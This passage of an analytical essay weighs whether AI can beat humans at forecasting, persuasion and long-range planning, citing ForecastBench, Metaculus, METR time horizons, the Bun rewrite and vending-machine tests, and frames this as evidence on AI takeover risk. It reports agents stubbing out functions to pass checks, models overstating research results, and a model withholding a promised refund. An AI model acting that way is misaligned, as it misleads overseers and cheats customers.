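Anyone can score a forecast once the outcome is known, so forecasting is a good test of the claim. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80 percent to an event that happens, and 30 percent and 60 percent to two events that do not. The squared differences are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, which average about 0.16. Someone who says 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

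The Brier score also gives irreducible error a precise meaning. If an event has a true chance p of happening and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The p(1 − p) part remains even for a forecaster who knows the true chance, and (q − p)² is the error added by misjudging it. When the true chance is 70 percent, a perfect forecaster still scores 0.21 on average, and one who says 60 percent scores 0.22. Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect claiming that, for geopolitical events, the best human forecasters have already brought (q − p)² close to zero.

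Nobody can directly check a forecast against the true chance, p, because people see only whether the event happened. The true chance also depends on what a forecaster could know. An election result that looks 60 percent likely to a newspaper reader might be 90 percent likely to someone who had read every campaign's private polls. Researchers can only test whether anything forecasts better than the best people do.

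### ForecastBench

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics, and found that the experts did barely better than chance. He later identified a small group who were much better, and called them superforecasters. Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, the main test of AI against superforecasters.

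Each round of ForecastBench has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which software writes from sources such as economic statistics, share prices, conflict records and Wikipedia. One example, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), asks whether the Philippines will have more riots over a 30-day period than its average for the past year. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on events or publish probabilities for them. The research group Epoch AI notes that the answers cannot be in any model's training data, because all the questions concern events that have not happened yet.

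*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 39 superforecasters answered once, on 21 July 2024. The institute uses the median of their forecasts as the human baseline. AI systems have answered other questions since then, so the institute adjusts every score for question difficulty.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters were ahead of AI by 0.017 Brier points early in 2026. By the formula above, a forecaster who misjudged every true probability by 13 percentage points would lose that much. Models had improved by 0.015 points in the previous year, from 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20. The researchers extrapolated that AI would draw level in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

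It happened, or nearly happened, a few months sooner. On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced the result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system was Cassi AI's. A test comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41 percent of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, also too high to show a real difference. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events.

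Cassi's program breaks a question into smaller ones, searches the web for each, and has several language models make forecasts. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces a single forecast. For a market question, the program compares this forecast with the market price and, if they differ greatly, has a model reconsider it.

Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by October the superforecasters scored 68.9 on the benchmark's index, the best AI 68.8, and ordinary people an average of 62.8. Always answering 50 percent scores 50 on this index, and perfect foresight scores 100. Even the best forecasters are closer to guessing than to perfection. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if most of the remaining error were irreducible, but it could also mean that people and machines are both still poor at the task.

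### Old scores and market prices

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. *Not So Fast*, which it published eight days after the announcement, mainly argues that AI systems keep improving while the human score is two years old. The superforecasters also had to answer many questions in little time, mostly alone and with hardly any chance to revise, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts as news arrives. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and in mid-October Harford reported that it was still gathering the human forecasts.

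The questions may favour machines too. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) notes that dataset questions reward looking up long records, and that developers now know which sources the questions come from. Some market questions also reward looking up records, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 update complained, conversely, that comparing one model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters is unfair to the model, because a crowd's median usually beats any one member.

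A more serious problem is that forecasters see the market price when they answer a market question. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted the price would score 70.9 on the index for market questions. Even when they saw the price, the institute's own baseline models scored only 68.1. Without it, they scored 51.5, little better than guessing.

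Dominus then tested whether each of 527 entries had beaten the price it was shown. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, beating the price by 0.022 and 0.017 Brier points. Each margin would be unlikely to arise by chance if tested alone, and Dominus thinks it fair to test them that way because other people had already singled out both entries. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

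The market, the superforecasters and the best AI all have nearly the same accuracy, which suggests that they are close to the limit of how accurate forecasts can be. But about half the market questions had a price within five points of 0 or 100 percent, and markets that certain are almost always right. Even a forecaster with far better judgment than any human would gain little on those questions, so its advantage would be hard to see in the average.

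Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI system with the market on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI only matched the market, and its own explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices, so it could not detect when they were wrong. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters' estimate stayed at 100 percent, while the market's was in the low 90s and the AI's was at times below 90, though a single meeting proves little.

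### Live contests on Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids relying on an old human score by having people and programs answer the same questions in the same season. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answered 99 of them, and the site hid their forecasts from the bots. Metaculus picked the ten bots that had done best on the questions the Pros did not answer, then compared those bots' combined forecast with the Pros' combined forecast. The table gives the bot team's average score per question against the Pros, where zero means the teams did equally well.

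| Season | Bot team's score | Were the Pros significantly better? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. Its p-value is 0.935, so it gives no reason to think that either team is better. The Pros do better when forecasters are compared individually. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. In the spring the bots were weaker than the Pros on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and stronger on numeric questions, but Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

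These results somewhat weaken Good Judgment's reply, which cited Metaculus in July as evidence that professionals were still leading "by a large margin". That was true until 2025. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about teams of trained people, and such a team has not yet lost to AI systems in this series.

Bots have done slightly better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions that is open to anyone. People took the top two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, a bot called Laertes led with 661 points, Ben Shindel was second with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports these standings. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, cautions that such contests are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons, since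 luck matters a good deal over fifty questions.

A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind partly because he now thinks judgment matters less than he used to believe. People often rely on judgment because the full analysis would take too long, and a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. In Narayanan's terms, some human error that looked intrinsic was computational.

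### Short questions and long ones

To test Barak and Edelman's claim about long horizons, researchers would need data on how an AI's lead or deficit against human forecasters changes as the horizon grows from a month to several years. ForecastBench could eventually provide this, because its questions run from a week to ten years ahead. But Good Judgment noted in April that only a fraction of them had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. The human baseline dates from July 2024, so nobody can yet have compared an AI with those superforecasters on questions more than two and a half years ahead. All the questions in Metaculus's spring tournament came due within about five months.

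The strongest results for AI come from short-term questions with plenty of data. In the Fortune article *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, Roberts (2026) reports that a system from the company Samaya beat analysts' earnings estimates 40 times out of 50. If the two were equally good, that would happen about once in 84,000 trials. But companies usually report higher earnings than analysts forecast, so a program that slightly raised every analyst estimate could also win most of the time.

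Forecasts of distant events can't yet be checked against outcomes, so the only evidence is whether forecasters agree. In July 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked two AI systems how likely it was that the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave estimates of 7 percent and 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent, though all three could be wrong in the same way. Alexander also asked about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with checks on data centres. The systems gave 1 percent and 2.2 percent, but he chose not to believe these estimates because he thought the question was too unlike those the systems had been shown to forecast well.

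He had some reason for doubt. In November he wrote that top forecasters, human and AI, had underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they had given AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. A struggle between humanity and a superintelligence would be at least as unfamiliar, so a good record on elections and interest rates is weak evidence of how well human or AI forecasters would foresee it.

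### Persuasion

Experiments on persuasion are harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, paid people for correct answers in an online quiz. During the quiz, they chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. The model changed people's answers more often than the human persuaders did, whether it was arguing for the right answer or a wrong one, and the people it misled earned less money.

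The quiz takers acted against their own interest only because they believed something false about a quiz question. That differs from persuading someone to knowingly give up their savings or their country's security. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants, while the prediction was about trained persuaders.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more effective, while tailoring the message to the individual mattered much less. The most persuasive models succeeded by producing many factual claims quickly, and more of those claims were false. This looks more like de Neufville's account of forecasting, in which the machine's advantage is the amount of material it can handle, than like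 the discovery of a hidden weakness in the human mind, which Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to exploit.

A change of opinion in a survey may also fade or fail to affect behaviour. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper on elections from the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses the limits of mass persuasion and considers AI alongside other influences on voters. But an AI seeking power might need to convince only a few well-placed people, which the limits of mass campaigns do not rule out.

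### A plateau or a rise

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats forecasting as a test between the two sides. Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things but said he had never found a decisive refutation of their prediction about forecasting. If AI matches the best human forecasters and then stops improving, he wrote, there may be something special about the human level, and they may also be right about persuasion and research. If AI far surpasses the best forecasters, it may do the same in other skills. He expected the answer to start becoming clear within a year and to be decisive after two.

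The argument works because nothing about a machine should make its improvement stop at the human level. Chess engines passed the world champion and kept improving. If forecasting programs with different methods all levelled off near the superforecasters, the simplest explanation would be that the programs and the superforecasters had both come close to the floor p(1 − p). That would support Barak and Edelman, because an AI could not beat people through better foresight if better foresight were impossible.

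A plateau could have other causes. People can use AI, and de Neufville says that top forecasters already do, so the gap between people and AI could stay at zero while both improved. Programs that rely on market prices might also stop improving once they are about as accurate as the market. To rule out these causes, researchers would need to compare forecasters against a fixed standard on questions that are still uncertain, and include some people working without AI.

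The results so far fit either outcome. Between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, the bot team gained almost 19 points on the Pros. Another gain of that size would put the bots about as far ahead as the Pros were in 2025, and it would then be very hard to argue that forecasting skill stops at the human level. From spring to summer 2026 they gained only one point, which could be the start of a plateau or just chance.

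If AI came to forecast much better than the best humans, that would refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, but it would not show that AI can do everything better. The gain might come from reading more documents and checking more past cases, which would help less where nobody has written down the relevant facts. The result would still weaken their case for a limit on AI's ability to persuade, because they give the same reason for both limits.

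### Forecasting and out-planning

Forecasters in these contests only estimate how likely an event is. Someone trying to cause the event needs to know what would happen after each action they might take, which is harder. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, which estimate how likely something is if something else happens. In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute around 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told Alexander in November 2026 that the systems were probably still behind the top superforecasters at conditional forecasting.

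Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Alexander's example is a forecast that the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. The forecast could be right because a bad economy makes voters turn to the Democrats, in which case stopping them from winning would not help the economy. A planner needs to know what the victory itself would cause. Nobody can replay an election, so the institute is testing AI on the strategy game *Freeciv*. The game serves as a simulator, as the rules of chess do for an engine, because researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see how the outcome differs.

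Opponents also respond to good forecasts. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. He said it could not repeat that growth because it had already taken the easy money and rivals with similar programs were now competing for the rest. Unlike the weather, a market changes when someone forecasts it well, and so would a government that noticed someone anticipating its decisions.

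Yet a small advantage in accuracy can help a planner more than a bystander. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70 percent and the market price implies 60. This error worsens the market's expected Brier score by only 0.01. But a trader who knows the true chance can pay 60 cents for a contract worth 70 cents on average, an expected profit of 17 percent. The trader can also ignore every market where the price is right. Averages over hundreds of benchmark questions hide this advantage, because forecasters must answer every question, while a planner can choose when to act.

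A planner with enough power can also make its forecasts come true. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz as saying that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to put them there. An AI that ran a country's ports would be very good at predicting shipments, even if its general foresight were poor. Irreducible error limits what an observer can know about events it does not control, and this limit weakens as its control grows.

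Speed and cost may give AI forecasters an advantage before accuracy does. A forecast from one of the AI systems Alexander tried took five minutes and cost $8, while he estimates that a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. An AI that was no more accurate than the best people could therefore get a forecast before every minor decision, while its opponents did so a few times a year. Its opponents can buy the same AI forecasts, though, so the advantage lasts only until they use them as often.

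## Whether AI can plan over months and years

A planner with excellent forecasts still has to carry out thousands of actions in a row without ruining the result. Barak and Edelman doubted that AI systems could easily learn to do this. They argued (Claim 4) that most long attempts in reinforcement learning hit a dead end and get no reward. A system that never gets a reward cannot learn which actions to prefer.

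### How quickly the reward disappears

Suppose each step has a chance p of leading to a dead end, and the reward comes only after H steps. The share of attempts that reach the reward is

(1 − p)^H

If each step has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, about 37 percent of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about 0.004 percent get through 1,000. The learner would need about 23,000 attempts, or 23 million steps, to earn one reward, and that reward wouldn't show which of the 1,000 steps had mattered.

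The result depends just as strongly on the error rate, as the table shows.

| Chance of a dead end per step | Attempts that survive 100 steps | Attempts that survive 1,000 steps | Length that half of attempts survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

A learner that makes fatal mistakes at a tenth the rate can attempt tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Under Claim 4, the limit on task length therefore depends on how far training can reduce the error rate, and on whether mistakes really are fatal.

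### How developers got around the problem

In 2022 reinforcement learning had succeeded at little besides games, and Barak and Edelman wrote that the most exciting advances in deep learning had come from other methods. Developers have since combined reinforcement learning with those methods. A language model first learns to predict text, the kind of short-term training that Barak and Edelman expected to produce powerful systems. When reinforcement learning starts, the model can already write a working program some of the time, so it earns rewards often enough to learn from them.

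In 2024 companies began releasing reasoning models, which use this combination to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI ability sped up at about that time. Programming and mathematics suit the method because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

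Checks along the way also help. Suppose that in the 1,000-step task with a 1 percent risk at each step, a test after every 100 steps shows whether the work so far is sound. After a failed test, the learner returns to the last sound version. Each stretch of 100 steps then takes 2.7 attempts on average, so the whole task takes about 2,700 steps instead of 23 million. The method requires a reliable test and a way to restore earlier work. A programmer has both, because a computer can run the tests and restore an earlier copy of the code, but someone negotiating a merger has neither.

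An agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions by itself, can also fix its own mistakes. If it makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1 percent of steps leave an uncorrected mistake. At that rate, shown in the second row of the table, 37 percent of attempts get through all 1,000 steps.

### The time-horizon record

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time the professionals took. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts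 a 50 percent success rate.

A time horizon measures how much human work a task contains, not how far ahead the agent plans. An agent usually finishes a two-hour task in much less than two hours. The work must also form one connected task. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up.

METR's data also bear on the dead-end calculation. If mistakes were random, an agent with a 50 percent chance on a task would succeed in all six runs on only one task in 64. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Most of its failures therefore came from something it could not do, rather than from random mistakes adding up over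 a long run. Retrying helps less with such failures, but more training can remove them.

The record time horizon has grown faster than most forecasts predicted. METR earlier estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 LessWrong post, calculated that they were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large enough share of companies' computing budgets that they could no longer increase it so quickly.

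In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. That month Cotra forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The uncertainty range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks that long. By May METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

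In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's update, which added longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, so the expected slowdown has not shown up yet. At that pace, the horizon would reach a work year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months, by the middle of 2028.

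The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis of its earlier data while treating the human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were unusually slow or fast. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The new long tasks add uncertainty because METR mostly estimated their human completion times instead of measuring them.

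Doublings of AI time horizons also don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Growth from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time, so this problem does not affect recent growth.

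A larger problem is that METR's original tasks, unlike most work, are self-contained, come with full instructions and have results that a program can score. METR found that success rates drop substantially when someone judges the work as a whole. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original ones. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used figures published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the length of real task that their systems could finish 80 percent of the time. Faisal reports that Naam arrived at 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, while METR's trend implied roughly 5 and 11 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

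Naam's comparison mixes different measures, so the exact ratio means little, but other tests support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead its index of AI ability, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### A year of engineering in eleven days

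Tests of this kind stop at tasks that take people days or weeks. For longer work the evidence comes from single projects, and one of the best documented is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. The program had 535,496 lines of Zig, and he estimated that a small team would need a full year to rewrite it. Copies of Claude, running almost without a break, did it in 11 days in May 2026.

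Sumner has an interest in the result, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. But other people use the new version. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has run on it since June, and Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, found signs of it in his own copy of the tool.

Sumner first spent three hours with Claude working out how to translate each pattern in the old code. Claude turned this into a written guide, and Sumner tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. One copy of Claude translated each file, and two others, which saw only the changes, had instructions to look for faults. Another copy then made the corrections. At the busiest point, the copies produced about 1,300 lines a minute.

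None of the new code worked at first. The compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which Sumner divided among 64 copies of Claude. Once the program ran, he checked it with Bun's existing tests, which contain a million checks and work whichever language the program is written in. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. The new version passed the tests on every type of computer on 14 May.

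The project shows how agents can get past the dead ends in Claim 4. The compiler and tests exposed mistakes soon after the agents made them, and a mistake in one file could be fixed without starting again. The agents made many mistakes. A couple of minutes into the main run, they began overwriting one another's work, until Sumner forbade the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty ones.

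With the empty functions, the system passed a check without doing the work. Barak and Edelman expected developers to be able to fix this kind of problem by standard technical means. Sumner read the output and added a rule that reviewers must reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The problem went away within hours, but a person had to notice it first.

Sumner also made the strategic decisions. He chose to translate everything at once and stay as close as possible to the old program, and he set the order of the stages. The old program was the standard for success. By Barak and Edelman's definition, the task was short-term despite its size, because anyone could judge the finished product. The project is strong evidence for their prediction that AI would excel at engineering, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can choose a strategy.

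Other large projects are less well documented. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. Simple operating systems are also common student projects, so the agents may have relied on examples they had seen. The five still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

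### Research without an answer to check against

Research is harder to check than a translated program. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

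Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training technique that worked as well as a recent human one, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Among models that had never seen the paper on the human technique, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of its improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models overstated their results in their own reports. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the technique.

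This is a demanding test. The researchers chose a method already known to work, and most human researchers trying to match it from scratch might also fail. The test covers only one technique so far, and 15 percent is more than nothing. The exaggerated reports are the more worrying result for anyone who wants to give long projects to an AI, because a manager would rely on such reports when there is no test to run.

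In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who originally wrote the questions rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that most evidence of AI doing research comes from narrow tasks with easily checked results.

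A result from Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) is an exception to this pattern. The paper tested how well models choose experiments, which many researchers regard as a matter of taste. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran them all. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

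The two sets of results may be compatible. A researcher choosing the next experiment learns from the last one, often within hours, and Opus 5.5 may be good at using that feedback. Someone deciding which question deserves a year's work, or whether a finding is worth publishing, gets much less feedback. If this explanation is right, the models are weak at making decisions without quick feedback, which is a narrower problem than a lack of judgment.

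AI can also speed up a long project without being in charge of it. METR studied research at Anthropic and estimated that the abilities of the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing part of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public cannot check the reasoning. If the estimate is right, AI doing many short tasks under human direction has already changed how fast a whole field moves.

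Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call the difference between tasks with checkable results and open-ended ones a "growing chasm". One possible explanation is that open-ended work is inherently hard to do much better than people do it, in which case the gap will last. Another is that developers have trained their models mostly on work that a program can score, in which case the gap should narrow as they find ways to train on human judgments or on results that take months to arrive. The improvement in designing tests over the past year fits the second explanation a little better, but METR has very few tasks of this kind.

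### AI shopkeepers

The closest tests of Barak and Edelman's AI chief executive have language models run vending machines. Backlund and Petersson (2025), of Andon Labs, built the simulator *Vending-Bench*, in which a language model orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each run started with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, and the one person who tried the same job finished with $844.

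In Vending-Bench, a test in which AI models run a simulated vending machine business, every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some misread delivery dates or forgot orders, then drifted into long digressions from which they rarely recovered. These breakdowns did not cluster around the point where a model's memory filled up, so a larger memory would probably not have prevented them. Average results can hide such failures, which matter a great deal to an owner with only one business.

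Later models earned more. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and finished a simulated year in the second version of the test with about $8,000, well below the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs had estimated a good strategy could earn. The company also found that the model had promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, which would have appeared in the bank balance only as a small gain.

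In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small, real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, choosing products and setting prices while people restocked the shelves. The business started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. The model sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discounts to staff who talked it into them. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of drinks that sold online for $15, it did not take the offer.

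In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models largely ended the loss-making weeks. Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI chief executive, another copy of Claude, which approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It helped more to make the shopkeeper follow simple procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before promising anything.

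The models lost money by failing at things an ordinary shopkeeper finds easy, such as remembering orders and refusing discounts, and their successors improved quickly. These losses had little to do with the unpredictability of the world, which was Barak and Edelman's main reason for doubting an AI chief executive. But a shop is also easy to manage, because sales figures come in every day, so its manager can replan constantly and never has to stick with a strategy that looks bad for years. Barak and Edelman doubted that boards would trust an AI with such a strategy, and running a vending machine can't show whether they were right.

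### Which parts of the 2022 forecast have held

Barak and Edelman predicted that AI would have a "sweet spot" at time horizons that were not too long, and that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. The second prediction has held up well. AI can now do in days some engineering that would take a team a year, but in 2025 it was still losing money when it ran a business selling snacks. Outside games, no one has shown an AI winning with a strategy that looks wrong at every stage.

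Their account of reinforcement learning has held up less well. They thought it had little success beyond games and faced a fundamental obstacle at long horizons. It has since become a main source of progress on long tasks, because pretraining, frequent checks and correcting mistakes made the obstacle much smaller. The sweet spot has also moved, and the limit has grown from minutes to a work week in a few years, so its current level gives little reassurance about where it will be in a few more.

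Their definition of a short-term goal has proved more accurate than their calculation. AI handled the enormous number of steps in the Bun project and failed at far smaller tasks that nobody could score, although under Claim 4 it should struggle as the number of steps grows. Agents have done best on work that fits the definition, even when it would take a person months.

This offers limited protection, because a hostile plan could consist largely of tasks whose results can be checked soon afterwards, such as breaking into a network, designing a machine or earning money. Somebody would still have to choose the tasks and put them in order, as Sumner did for Bun. Current systems seem weakest at that kind of choice, although researchers also find it the hardest ability to measure.

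Barak has since worked on AI safety at OpenAI, and his later arguments depend less on the limits of long-range planning. His essay *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) argues that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. Discussing *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, he thought its dates were too early and expected progress to continue along METR's trend without a sudden explosion. He pictured several companies releasing models so often that each would be only a little better than the last, and also better aligned if developers did their job.

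One of the scenario's authors replied that tests catch only some kinds of misalignment, so each model could look safer than the one before while having worse hidden faults. Barak's later position is also harder to reconcile with the 2022 essay than it appears. METR's trend is exponential, so if it continues, AI will before long handle projects of a year or more. Safety would then depend on rival systems being close in capability and on developers being able to see what goals those systems are pursuing.

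## How much a strong mind can do with little information

A chess engine sees every piece, knows every rule and can practise without limit. In the real world, rivals hide facts from a planner, nobody may know the rules that govern a new situation, and there may be no simulator to practise in. AI systems have coped very well with hidden facts in games, but unknown rules and the lack of a simulator are harder to overcome.

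### Hidden facts

In chess, a good move is good no matter how often a player makes it. Facebook AI (2019), announcing its poker program Pluribus, explained that poker is different because opponents soon learn to fold if a player bets heavily only with strong cards. The value of a bet therefore depends on how often the player makes the same bet with weak cards.

Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100. The opponent can pay $100 to see the cards, and wins $200 if the bet was a bluff. If one in three such bets is a bluff, an opponent who always pays wins $200 a third of the time and loses $100 the rest of the time, which averages zero. Folding also gains nothing, so the opponent can't profit either way. The bettor achieves this by bluffing in the right proportion, without knowing the opponent's cards.

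In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is always a strategy that doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, it is to pick at random, choosing each option a third of the time. A program can get close to such a strategy by playing against itself, and it can then win when its opponent makes mistakes.

In January 2017 the poker program Libratus played four specialists in two-player poker for 20 days. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands (Brown and Sandholm, 2017, *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*). A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Some of the program's tactics were new to its opponents. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes its aggressive "overbets", which the best players did not use at the time.

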